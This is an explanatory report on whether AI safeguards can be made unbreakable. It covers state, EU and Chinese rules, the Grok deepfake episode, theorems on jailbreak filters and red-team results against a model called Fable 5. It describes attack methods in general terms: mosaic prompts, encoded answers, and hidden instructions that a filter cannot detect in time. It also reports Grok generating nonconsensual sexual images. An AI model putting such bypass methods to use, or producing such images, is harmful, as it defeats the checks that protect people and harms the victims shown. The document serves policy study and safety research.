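Other governments have put their demands in writing, as the US government had three years earlier. In July 2023, under President Biden, seven AI companies including Anthropic accepted the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*. They promised "internal and external red-teaming", which means giving people permission to try to defeat a system's safeguards. They also promised to share information about "attempts to circumvent safeguards" and to reward outsiders who report weaknesses. The companies recognised that their systems "may continue to have weaknesses and vulnerabilities even after robust red-teaming". They were promising reasonable care, with no penalties attached, and they treated later bypasses as something to expect and report.

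The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers of the most expensive models to "take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards" against critical harm. The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain causes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or comparably serious harm. It would also have barred developers from releasing a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable such harm.

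To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it investigated risks. The bill called these considerations "relevant but not conclusive". In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi explained to readers who feared a stricter standard that no one would have had to prove a model safe or prevent every harm. Developers would even have had to sign an annual statement assessing the risk that following their own protocol might not be enough.

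Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and convened a group of experts to propose another approach, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill's successor. Newsom signed the successor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), on September 29, 2025. It requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how they review the "adequacy of mitigations" before deploying a model, but SB 53 sets no level that the mitigations must reach, so in effect the state holds each developer to a standard the developer chooses.

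SB 53 also prohibits developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models, or about how they manage it. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that publicly promised that nobody could bypass its safeguards against, say, help with biological weapons would have trouble calling the promise reasonable if it had written elsewhere that such a guarantee is probably impossible. A company that publicly gave federal officials such a guarantee might therefore expose itself to a penalty in California.

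New York moved in the same direction. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" and prohibited deployment where such a risk remained. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes that became law on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended version, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the earlier text and largely follows SB 53. From January 1, 2027, the attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", among other violations.

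Both states thus dropped their limit on how much risk a model may create but still require developers to do what they say. As a result, the states may also learn about fewer bypasses. SB 1047 would have required developers to report a critical failure of their technical controls within 72 hours if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, and the first RAISE Act had a similar rule. Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, developers must report incidents that involve death, injury or other catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its own developer. A jailbreak that nobody has yet used to hurt anyone doesn't qualify, so a company in Anthropic's position would not have to tell either state about a bypass like Amazon's.

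The two Californian texts also contain a comparison promise, which is stricter than the one Anthropic relied on. SB 1047 did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get "from sources other than a covered model" (a very expensive one). SB 53 excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model", and foundation models include cheap general-purpose ones too. This exclusion would cover the catalogued flaws in Amazon's test, but Anthropic could not use it for the planted ones by showing that other companies' models could find them as well. Nothing in Amazon's report came near SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so the exclusion makes no practical difference here. It would matter in a graver case, because a developer could not excuse dangerous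 answers by showing that its competitors' models give them too.

### The European Union and China

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to mitigate the risks that these models create. In July 2025, the European Commission published an accompanying Code of Practice, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as voluntary guidance on how to comply. Developers who sign its *Safety & Security Chapter* commit to using safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The chapter gives jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks as examples of this pressure. In a fine-tuning attack, someone retrains the model to remove its refusals.

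The word "sufficiently" means this is not an absolute guarantee. A safeguard is sufficient if the remaining risk is acceptable, and the developer must define in advance what risk it will accept and justify that choice. It must also leave a margin for error in that judgement, to cover uncertainties including "mitigations being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". The developer must therefore plan for its safeguards to fail and show that the risk would still be acceptable. If it cannot show this, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model until it can.

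The Code also sets a high standard of care. Its signatories recognise that they will often need "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The Code lists techniques that provide "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" as one of several example safeguards, alongside filters and limits on access.

Before releasing a model, the developer must give the Commission's AI Office a report that justifies the release and describes the limitations of the safeguards and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Had Anthropic filed such a report for Fable 5, regulators could have checked whether a bypass like Amazon's was among those conditions. They would have had an agreed starting point for the argument by telephone on June 12. The AI Office began enforcing the AI Act only on August 2, 2026, seven weeks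 after that call, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

China takes a more numerical approach. In February 2024 its national cybersecurity standards committee, known as TC260, published basic security requirements for generative AI services, and a national standard on the same subject followed in 2025. Under the 2024 document, a provider keeps a bank of questions that its model should refuse, tests the model on at least 300 of them drawn at random, and passes if the model refuses at least 95%, so a model tested on 300 questions can answer 15 of them and still pass.

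This is a modest testing promise. The rate measures how the model responds to prepared questions, so it doesn't show how the model would respond to someone who kept rewording a request until it worked. Much of the content the Chinese requirements cover is also political and has little to do with cyberattacks. But they include a rule that the American and European texts lack. The model may refuse no more than 5% of a second set of questions that it should answer, so a Chinese provider cannot pass simply by making its model refuse nearly everything. Nobody set a limit on refusals for Anthropic's repair of Fable 5.

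### The Grok case

Governments blocked an AI system over its safeguards five months before the order against Fable 5. Around the beginning of January 2026, users of X, Elon Musk's social network, were asking its chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok complied. Most of the victims were women, and some were children. One fake image showed Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which relays a Politico report. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, and Malaysia blocked it the next day.

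Both countries restored access to Grok within about three weeks. Malaysia's communications regulator did so on January 23, after X introduced further safeguards, and said it would keep monitoring the service. Indonesia followed on February 1, after its communications ministry received a letter from X listing the steps the company was taking against misuse. The ministry called the restoration conditional and kept the right to block Grok again. Both governments accepted these measures without requiring X to show that no one could ever make such an image with Grok again.

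The evidence of harm was much stronger in the Grok case than in the Fable 5 case. Grok's users had produced the images in public and in large numbers, mostly with plain requests rather than jailbreaks. In the Fable 5 case in June, the US government cited a risk, and the public evidence was a demonstration on flaws that had been catalogued or planted. A government might still reasonably ask for more where the possible damage is greater. A cyberattack on a power grid could do more damage than a fake photograph, but that doesn't make an absolute guarantee any easier to give.

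Officials in Jakarta or Kuala Lumpur could also test the fix themselves by asking Grok for a prohibited image. An official who asks Fable 5 to repair some code would find it harder to tell whether the answer would help an attacker.

The Grok images also led to a European ban on AI systems that make sexualised deepfakes. EU lawmakers and governments agreed to it after what Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) calls global outrage over the images. The ban is part of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on July 27, 2026, as ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026) reports. The ban has applied since December 2.

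The ban prohibits anyone from selling a system in the EU that is meant for making sexual images of people without their consent, or sexual images of children. For systems that could make such images but are meant for something else, the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) describes a prohibition on selling them "without reasonable safety measures". The EU therefore asks general-purpose developers for reasonable care, even with material that hardly anyone defends.

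What counts as reasonable is still undecided. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until January 8, 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Companies that break the ban already face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Enforcement has started slowly. On the first day, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible, according to a German think tank's research cited by UA.News. Regulators did not need to judge safety measures to act against these sites, because the sites exist to make the banned images.

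### What a regulator could check

Testing can disprove an absolute guarantee but cannot confirm it. A regulator that demanded one would have to take the developer's word or wait for a counterexample, which would probably appear soon for a popular model. Since every current model would fail, the regulator could take any of them offline at any time, and companies could not predict which models it would choose.

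There is still a respectable argument for the demand. If a model could help someone kill thousands of people, a government may decide that nobody should release it until its safeguards are certain to hold. For now, that amounts to a ban on release, and the government could say so directly. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act would have barred release where the risk was unreasonable. Officials and developers would then have argued about how large the risk was, instead of whether a bypass existed.

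The repair promise is the easiest to check. A testing body such as CAISI can keep a collection of reported bypasses and run them again after each update. It needs reports that don't depend on the developer's goodwill. The European Code helps with this, because a developer that signs it can normally delay the publication of outside evaluators' findings by no more than 30 business days. A government that accepts this promise instead of an absolute guarantee gives up protection against the first person to use a new bypass. If that person is a criminal who keeps it secret, the repair may come very late.

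A regulator can check a testing promise by watching the tests or, if it has enough detail, repeating them. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to replicate them. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act require developers to publish only summaries of their assessments and results, and to state how much outside evaluators were involved. A state official could read in such a summary that testers found no universal jailbreak, but might not learn how thoroughly they had searched for one.

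To test the comparison promise, the regulator would give the same tasks to the bypassed model and to the alternatives. The tasks must be hard enough to reveal differences between the models, and those in Anthropic's comparison may not have been. Intelligence agencies might know of attack tools that the public doesn't, and could judge better than a company what an attacker already has. A government that settles for this promise accepts that the general level of danger may rise, as long as no single model is much more dangerous than the rest.

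Courts have long experience of judging care and can compare a company's conduct with its own rules and its competitors' practice, though usually only after something has gone wrong. But a developer may do everything right and an attacker may still succeed, leaving the victims to bear the loss. Even if the developer did break the rules, New York's amended act gives victims no right to sue over the violation. The act has the same threshold for a catastrophe as SB 53, but the attorney general can recover at most $1 million for a first violation.

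## Whether an unbreakable safeguard is possible in principle

Testing can never confirm an absolute guarantee, but a guarantee that nobody can confirm might still be true. The security experts who called the demand on Anthropic impossible were making a stronger claim, that no developer could make such a guarantee true for a model worth using. The argument for this claim has three premises:

1. People can give a general-purpose model a practically unlimited range of inputs, while developers train its safeguards on a finite number of examples.
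2. Whether an answer does harm often depends on who asked for it and what they combine it with, and the text of the request need not show either.
3. A filter that costs much less to run than the model cannot recognise everything that the model can understand.

If these premises hold, any filter that leaves the model useful will let some harmful use through. Since 2023, researchers have proved theorems supporting each premise. The theorems concern idealised models and filters, so how far they apply to a product like Fable 5 depends on how closely it resembles those idealised versions.

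### Unlimited inputs and finite training

A classifier learns from examples which requests to block and which to allow, and it must estimate where the boundary runs between those examples. For this reason, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, concludes in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that all models are vulnerable in principle. More data improves the estimate, but no model generalises perfectly. The examples can also cover only a tiny fraction of possible requests, because a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces allows 10^500 different texts of just 100 pieces.

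*BarrierSteer* (2026) presents a method for steering a model's internal states away from harmful answers and disclaims any worst-case guarantee on the same grounds. It adds that a state the detector classifies as safe can still lead to harmful text, because the model keeps processing it.

*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) uses mathematical logic to explain that safety is a claim about every input, so passing every test does not prove a system safe. A proof has to come from reasoning about the system itself. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) tried this on three classifiers that its researchers had trained to detect toxic language. They searched mathematically for a failure anywhere in a whole region of harmful inputs, rather than trying attacks one by one, and found holes in all three classifiers however they drew the regions. These classifiers were much simpler than a commercial safeguard,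 so the result can only suggest that Fable 5's safeguards have holes too.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that under certain assumptions a prompt that brings out the bad behaviour must exist. They treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved component, P₊, and an ill-behaved one, P₋:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

Here P is the probability that the model gives to each possible text, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved component before anyone enters a prompt. Training a model to refuse makes α small. A prompt changes the weights, because the model continues a text in the manner of whichever component was more likely to have written it. The main assumption is that the components are distinguishable, meaning that each further sentence typical of P₋ shifts the balance towards P₋ by at least an amount β on average. Wolf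 and colleagues score behaviour from −1 to +1 and suppose that P₋ never scores above some negative level γ on average. Then there is a prompt that pushes the whole model's average score below γ + ε, for any ε above zero, and its length in sentences is

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4).

Since α appears only inside a logarithm, making the bad behaviour much rarer lengthens the required prompt very little. In experiments on Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated log 1/α at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. If log 1/α is 24, β is 10 and ε is 0.1, the required prompt is about three sentences long, even though the ill-behaved component starts with a weight of only one in 26 billion. Making that weight another million times smaller would add about 1.4 sentences. When Wolf and colleagues tried such prompts on a version of Llama 2 trained to behave well, its behaviour did deteriorate after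 about three sentences. A protective instruction placed before the user's text delayed this by about one sentence.

These experiments concerned traits such as agreeableness, which are far from writing exploits, and the researchers used a model they had trained to misbehave in place of P₋. The theorem does not apply when α is exactly zero, as it might be if the developer kept the relevant knowledge out of the training data. It also does not cover a separate classifier that reads and blocks prompts, which is what Fable 5 has. Wolf and colleagues point out that a limit on prompt length could in theory protect a well-trained model. But they suspect that training a model to refuse raises β and so shortens the prompt needed to make it misbehave, since they measured a β five times smaller in a model without such training.

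A later theorem, in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026), concerns the trade-off between safety and usefulness. It assumes that a model's behaviour varies with its input as a real-analytic function, a very smooth kind of function whose values on one small region determine its values everywhere in the surrounding connected space. One set of weights therefore cannot exactly match one ideal on harmful inputs and a different ideal on harmless ones. This is a serious obstacle only if an exact match is required, because a model could still come extremely close to both ideals.

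Some researchers offer guarantees against jailbreaks. Many use smoothing, in which a program makes several randomly altered copies of a prompt and goes by the majority verdict. The alterations usually break attacks that depend on precise wording. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, certify a model against every variant of a prompt within a stated distance. On Llama 3, their method cut the success rate of one family of automated attacks from 84.2% to 1.2% and kept 94.1% of the model's usefulness on harmless requests. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) presents another smoothing method, which works on any model, and reports that it also withstands attacks designed to defeat it.

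*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defences that inspect prompts, examined the conditions behind such certificates. The certificate for SmoothLLM holds only if the attack is at the end of the prompt and stops working when a few characters change. The one for Erase-and-Check holds only if the attack is a single block of limited length at the end. An attack that depends on the meaning of the whole request meets neither condition. The certificates are mathematically valid, but they cover only attacks similar to a known kind, while an absolute guarantee has to cover every prompt.

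### What the text of a request leaves out

Even a filter that understood every request perfectly would lack information that the request does not contain. Suppose a family has an AI assistant that knows the household's plans, and its one rule is that Maya must not find out about her surprise party. On Monday, Maya asks whether the car is free on Saturday evening, and the assistant replies that her father is driving it to the lake house. On Tuesday, she asks where the folding chairs are, and it says they are at the lake house. On Wednesday, she asks whether anything needs collecting from the shops this week, and it tells her that a cake for twenty will be ready on Saturday. No answer mentions a party, and anyone in the house might have asked any of the questions. Together, the answers reveal the day, the place and the number of guests.

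The assistant could refuse to discuss cars, chairs and cakes. But Maya's father is organising the party and needs these same answers.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, call this kind of attack a mosaic prompt and argue that it works against almost any filter, because the filter judges each exchange separately while the user combines the pieces elsewhere. Software is especially easy to divide because most parts of a harmful program also occur in ordinary ones. Even a model that may give only two different answers can leak any forbidden text, one bit at a time. This requires a model that follows instructions very reliably and a filter that does little to screen the requests.

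To use mosaic prompts, an attacker also has to know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. Maya, for example, had to suspect a party before her questions could help her. A model that will print every letter of the alphabet has not revealed a secret document, because only someone who already has the document knows how to arrange the letters. The attack therefore helps most when someone knows how the pieces fit together but cannot produce them. How often real attackers are in that position has to be judged case by case.

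The premise that the text does not show who is asking is true of a public chatbot, but a company can identify users in other ways. If the assistant is told who is asking, it can refuse Maya and answer her father. CNAS lists verified identity among the possible responses to a serious jailbreak, and Glukhov and colleagues recommend limits on access. A record of past questions also helps, because Maya's three questions look suspicious together.

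Yet Maya could get a cousin to ask one of the questions, or her father could accidentally reveal something. With verification, the guarantee therefore depends on people rather than texts, and it is only as good as the vetting. Verification suits a model like Mythos 5, which has a short list of approved organisations, much better than one that anybody can sign up to use.

Glukhov and colleagues also proved a theorem about disguised answers. They assume that the model can put its answer into any reversible code the user describes, and that the filter receives only the coded answer. They also require the filter to block any coded version of a forbidden text that the recipient can decode. Any innocent text is the coded form of a forbidden text under some code, so a filter that cannot determine which codes the user knows would have to permit every answer or none. Unlike many impossibility results,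 this one holds even for answers of limited length.

The theorem depends heavily on which text the filter reads. A filter that reads the request as well as the answer may find the instructions for the code there, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result does not cover such a filter. Fable 5's larger classifier reads questions and answers together. But the instructions for the code may themselves be a program, in which case the filter has to determine what the program will do.

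### Predicting what a program will do

A program might perform a long calculation and delete a folder only if the calculation finishes. To determine whether the program will delete the folder, a filter has to determine whether the calculation will finish. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no single procedure can answer this question correctly for every program. In 1953, Henry Rice extended the result to every non-trivial question about a program's input-output behaviour, rather than the wording of its code. Glukhov and colleagues applied Rice's theorem to language models and concluded that no filter can reliably determine, for every program, whether its behaviour is permissible.

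Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, define a policy as a set of forbidden texts and call a filter exact if it blocks everything in the set and passes everything else. They prove that if a model can produce any finite text, an exact filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable, which means that some algorithm always finishes and correctly determines whether a given text is forbidden. Such an algorithm would itself be an exact filter, and anyone who had an exact filter could use it to determine whether any given text is forbidden.

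A filter can perfectly enforce a ban on a list of phrases because the ban is decidable, meaning an algorithm can always determine whether a text violates it. No algorithm can do this for a ban on programs that would ever delete a folder. When a policy is undecidable like this, any filter that blocks every forbidden text also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

Real models, however, stop at some maximum length. This leaves only finitely many forbidden texts, so an exact filter exists mathematically, if only as an extremely long list. Amer and colleagues show that for an undecidable policy no general method can produce these filters for every length, but this doesn't rule out a filter for one particular system. A perfect filter for a fixed set of texts is therefore possible in principle for Fable 5, but nobody knows how to build one. Glukhov and colleagues concede the same point about Rice's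 theorem, and cite the long struggle to detect computer viruses as evidence that the problem is hard in practice too.

A filter can make infinitely many errors and still err very rarely. Amer and colleagues prove that, for any fixed pattern of use, some filter blocks every forbidden text and wrongly blocks permitted ones as rarely as desired, although no general method can find it. Attackers do not follow the usual pattern, so they treat attacks separately. The expected loss from one use of the model is at least the chance that the user is an attacker, times the attacker's chance of success, times the damage. If one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker, 1% of attacks succeed and each success does $1 million of damage, that minimum is $1 per use. If a better filter cuts the success rate to 0.01%, the minimum drops to one cent. An impossibility theorem is compatible with either success rate,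 because it concerns only whether a filter can rule out success altogether.

A company does not need to predict what a program will do if it runs the program itself, sees every action and can stop each one. It can stop the program just before it deletes a folder, for example. Amer and colleagues prove that this kind of monitor can be exact if someone has listed the harmful actions in advance. Anthropic could use such a monitor on software that Fable 5 operates on Anthropic's own computers, but not on code that a user copies from a chat and runs at home.

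### Filters that cost less than the model

A filter that is possible in theory may still take too long to run. Companies want cheap filters, since one as large as the model would greatly raise the cost of every answer and would itself need checking. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, showed that when a filter has less computing power than the model, there can be harmful prompts it cannot detect.

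Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. The classic puzzle asks for the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by n, where n is the product of two secret prime numbers. Someone who does not know the primes has to start with r and square t times in succession, and extra computers don't help. With n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, this takes ten squarings and gives 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can get the same answer faster by multiplying 6 by 10 (one less than each prime) to get 60, finding that 2^10 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and calculating 2^4 = 16. Real puzzles use numbers so large that nobody can find the primes, and the choice of t sets the delay.

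Ball and colleagues imagine a harmful instruction hidden in an innocent-looking prompt and locked in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not. Their main theorem is that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is some model and some source of harmful prompts that no filter running much faster than the model can distinguish from the innocent source. If the model shares a secret with the attacker, the result extends to filters with far more computing power.

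The impossibility proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which most cryptographers would accept but nobody has proven. A quantum computer could break the classic puzzle, though newer puzzles rely on problems that may resist one. If the assumption were false, the proof would fail, but that would not give anyone a good filter.

A greater limitation is that Ball and colleagues designed the model in their theorem to unlock hidden instructions, and they call its behaviour contrived. They proved that some models defeat every outside filter that uses little computing power, but not that Fable 5 is one of them. In defence of such constructions, they cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, which exploited a flaw that had looked like a theoretical curiosity. The theft is a good reason to take contrived attacks seriously, but it doesn't show how likely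 this one is.

Ball and colleagues' theorem about answers is in one respect more troubling, because it applies even to a filter that runs for longer than the model. For every model, they construct another that gives harmful answers which no efficient filter can distinguish from the original's. They define harm by a rule that neither the model nor the filter can access, which represents events in the outside world. One of their examples is a complicated business plan that subtly steers a company away from certain clients. Nobody may be able to tell from reading such a plan what it will do. They agree that filtering is easy when the harm is easy to see in the answer, as with blunt instructions for a crime.

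*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) uses no cryptography but reaches a similar conclusion about defences wrapped around a model. It concludes that no defence can eliminate every failure if it preserves the model's usefulness and is continuous, meaning that small changes to a prompt have small effects. However, a classifier that either blocks a request or lets it through is not continuous, since changing one word can reverse its decision. The theorem therefore has little bearing on such classifiers.

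Fable 5 also departs from the assumptions of Ball and colleagues, whose filters have no access to the inside of the model. Fable 5's first-stage probe reads the model's activations, so it can use the model's own understanding of the prompt. The premise about low-compute filters is therefore weakest here. But developers train the probe on examples, so its classifications of inputs unlike those examples are still guesses. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety has to come from within the model, whose "intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment".

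### Guarantees that give up usefulness

All of these arguments hold only if the model must remain useful. Otherwise, a filter that blocks every answer would provide an absolute guarantee against harmful ones. Glukhov and colleagues describe a less drastic version, in which users choose from approved requests and receive approved answers. The provider could then check every combination in advance, if it had the resources to check so many. The result would work much like a large lookup table, and few people would pay for it as a general assistant.

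Refusing a whole field, such as cybersecurity, is not a complete safeguard, because a classifier still has to recognise which requests belong to the field, and people can look for requests that it misclassifies. The refusal is absolute only if the company permits a fixed list of requests and blocks everything else. Not releasing the model protects it from the public's prompts, but not from theft or from the company's own staff.

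Withholding answers can itself be dangerous. Amer and colleagues suggest that a security tool could exclude an unfamiliar approach that someone needed to recognise a vulnerability. They offer this only as a possibility, but it matches Moussouris's objection to the order against Fable 5. If she is right, a government that accepted no risk from the model's answers would face an unknown amount of risk from flaws that defenders failed to repair as a result.

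### What experts and institutions have concluded

On June 12, Anthropic said it doubted that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was possible with present methods, but it cited no theorem. The company had an interest in making this claim because it had just failed to meet that standard. But The Decoder reports that OpenAI, a competitor, has warned that nobody may ever fully solve prompt injection, a related attack that hides instructions in material the model reads.

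NIST, the standards agency within the US Commerce Department, has published a similar conclusion. It announced a proof that no fixed set of guardrails is universally robust against prompts that adapt to it. The proof draws on Kurt Gödel's result that any consistent set of rules for arithmetic, if strong enough, leaves some true statements unproved. NIST advises developers to keep monitoring and updating their guardrails instead of treating security as something they finish once. The proof, which came from an agency in Lutnick's own department, counts against the strictest version of what officials wanted from Anthropic.

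The theorems of Ball and colleagues concern outside filters and models built to defeat those filters. Some accounts overstate their scope. Quanta Magazine's headline *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), for example, suggests that they apply to every AI protection.

The more optimistic experts think developers can make jailbreaks rare and difficult. CNAS regards all models as vulnerable in principle, but also holds that developers can harden their defences enough to keep successful attacks to a minimum. Both of CNAS's claims can be true, because a safeguard could have a flaw that nobody finds for years. Most people would call that safeguard excellent, even though an absolute guarantee would have been false all along.

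### Where "impossible" is the right word

An absolute guarantee against harmful use can fairly be called impossible for a useful general-purpose model that is open to the public. The strongest reason is missing context, which limits any filter that sees only text, however large or clever. This argument assumes neither unlimited inputs nor unproven cryptography. Developers also cannot vouch for inputs they have not seen, because learning from finite examples is difficult. The theorem about filters that use little compute is a further reason for caution, but the conclusion does not depend on it.

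The theorems don't rule out weaker promises that don't cover all inputs, such as promises about testing, comparison or care. A promise to repair known bypasses covers only a finite list, which a developer can work through. A tester can measure how often Anthropic's June repair stops the technique behind the order without considering every possible prompt.

Amer and colleagues therefore advise governments to replace "never" with a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and kind of attacker. They also call it a moral failure for a company to use the impossibility of perfection as an excuse.

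A government can demand that a harm never happen if the harm is an action the company can specify, detect and stop. For example, it could require that software operated by Fable 5 on Anthropic's computers never connect to an address outside an approved list, and Anthropic could enforce that rule without exception if it monitored every connection. Anthropic could not similarly guarantee that Fable 5 will never help anyone plan an attack on a network.

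## What safeguard tests have found and what they can prove

The evidence on how well Fable 5's own safeguards work comes from people who try to break them, because there is no mathematical proof of it. AI companies hire these testers or offer them bounties, and government institutes employ their own. One successful attack proves that a bypass exists, but it is much harder to draw conclusions when testers fail. Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 in June 2026 relied largely on such failures.

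### Anthropic's classifier trials

Anthropic introduced its first classifiers of this kind in January 2025. One checked requests, and another checked answers without seeing the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports how outside testers fared against that design and three later ones. The testers received eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and looked for a single technique to get detailed answers to all of them. Language models graded the answers against a list of points. An answer counted as harmful if it covered at least half as many points as an answer from a model without safeguards. Anthropic called a technique a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight.

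| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Techniques that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers (2025) | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| A probe, then a classifier (January 2026) | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Fable 5's safeguards follow the last of these designs. Anthropic estimates from its logs that testers spent about 1,736 hours attacking them. The person who found the one high-risk vulnerability needed 30 hours.

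Whether the testers found a universal jailbreak depends on the definition. Anthropic reported that no technique drew sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. But a footnote in the same paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the questions in a field. More than five out of eight is a majority, so by that definition the testers may well have found one.

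The zero for the third design also needs correcting. According to another footnote, experts working outside the bounty programme used substantial effort and automated tools to find universal jailbreaks that participants had missed in 569,000 attempts.

A bypass can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Anthropic tried two attacks on the 2025 design while Claude Opus 4 answered difficult science questions. The model's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. The size of the gap between the two attacks worried Anthropic, because it suggests that attackers could develop techniques that reduce the model's performance less.

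### What a run of failures proves

If every attempt has the same chance p of success and no attempt affects another, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If p were any higher, n straight failures would happen less than 5% of the time, so statisticians say with 95% confidence that p is at most 3/n. For 198,000 failed attempts, the limit is 0.0015%, or one success in 66,000. At that rate, a million attempts would still produce about 15 successes.

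By the same arithmetic, the trials are weak evidence of improvement. Against the 2025 design, testers found four techniques that answered all eight questions in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 1.1 such techniques on average, and none about 32% of the time. The January result could easily have occurred with safeguards no better than the old ones. The count of high-risk vulnerabilities is somewhat stronger evidence. At the old rate, testers would have found 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also replayed about 7,000 recorded exchanges. A probe combined with a classifier let fewer attacks through than either did alone, but Anthropic had tuned the combination on the same recordings.

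All of this assumes attempts are independent, which they are not when people learn from failure. Someone who has failed 500 times has given up some ideas and improved others, so the next attempt has a better chance than the first. Many of the 198,000 attempts were probably small variations on one another. If they contained only 500 different ideas, the limit would be 3/500, or 0.6% per idea. And once someone has a universal jailbreak, success goes from very unlikely to almost certain, both for that person and for anyone they share it with.

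Block rates have the same weakness. An attacker facing a 99% block rate has a 63% chance of getting through within 100 attempts and a 95% chance within 300, if attempts are independent. But the same block rate could also occur if the 1% that gets through all comes from one technique that always works. An attacker who knew that technique would then succeed every time, while others might try for years without success.

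Counting hours of work accounts for testers' learning better than counting attempts does. If testers found universal jailbreaks at a steady rate, finding none in 1,736 hours would mean, with 95% confidence, that the rate was no more than one per 580 hours. But most of those hours came from people who never found even a high-risk vulnerability. For a government worried about skilled attackers, the 30 hours that the successful tester needed is a more relevant figure.

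### Fable 5 before its release

In its launch report for Fable 5, Anthropic described several tests of the cybersecurity safeguards. Most used realistic attack tasks, such as writing ransomware or breaking into a target system. Anthropic chose tasks that its older models could usually complete, so that a model's failure to complete one would reflect the safeguards and not a lack of ability.

| Testers | Target | Effort | Result |
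|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two bypasses, each for a single task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No bypass |
| UK AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | A bypass for single questions, then partial success on longer tasks |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier bypass, and about five more on another method | A working Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks, but no universal jailbreak |
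| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards | About 20 hours on ransomware | No bypass |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed, against 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |

Testers spent the thousand hours that Anthropic advertised at launch on Opus 4.8, but Help Net Security, for example, reported the figure as a test of Fable 5's safeguards. Substituting Opus 4.8 is reasonable, because the classifier was the same and Anthropic had trained the probe on the same data, but the probe read a different model's activations. Unlike paying customers, the bounty's participants also had no API access, so they could not automate their attacks on a large scale, and they could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block.

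UK AISI's testers attacked the final launch version of Fable 5's safeguards. Within a few hours, they had a technique that got the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking, including finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several consecutive steps of an attack. They could not reliably get it to complete a long task, but they were changing the technique in ways they thought might work.

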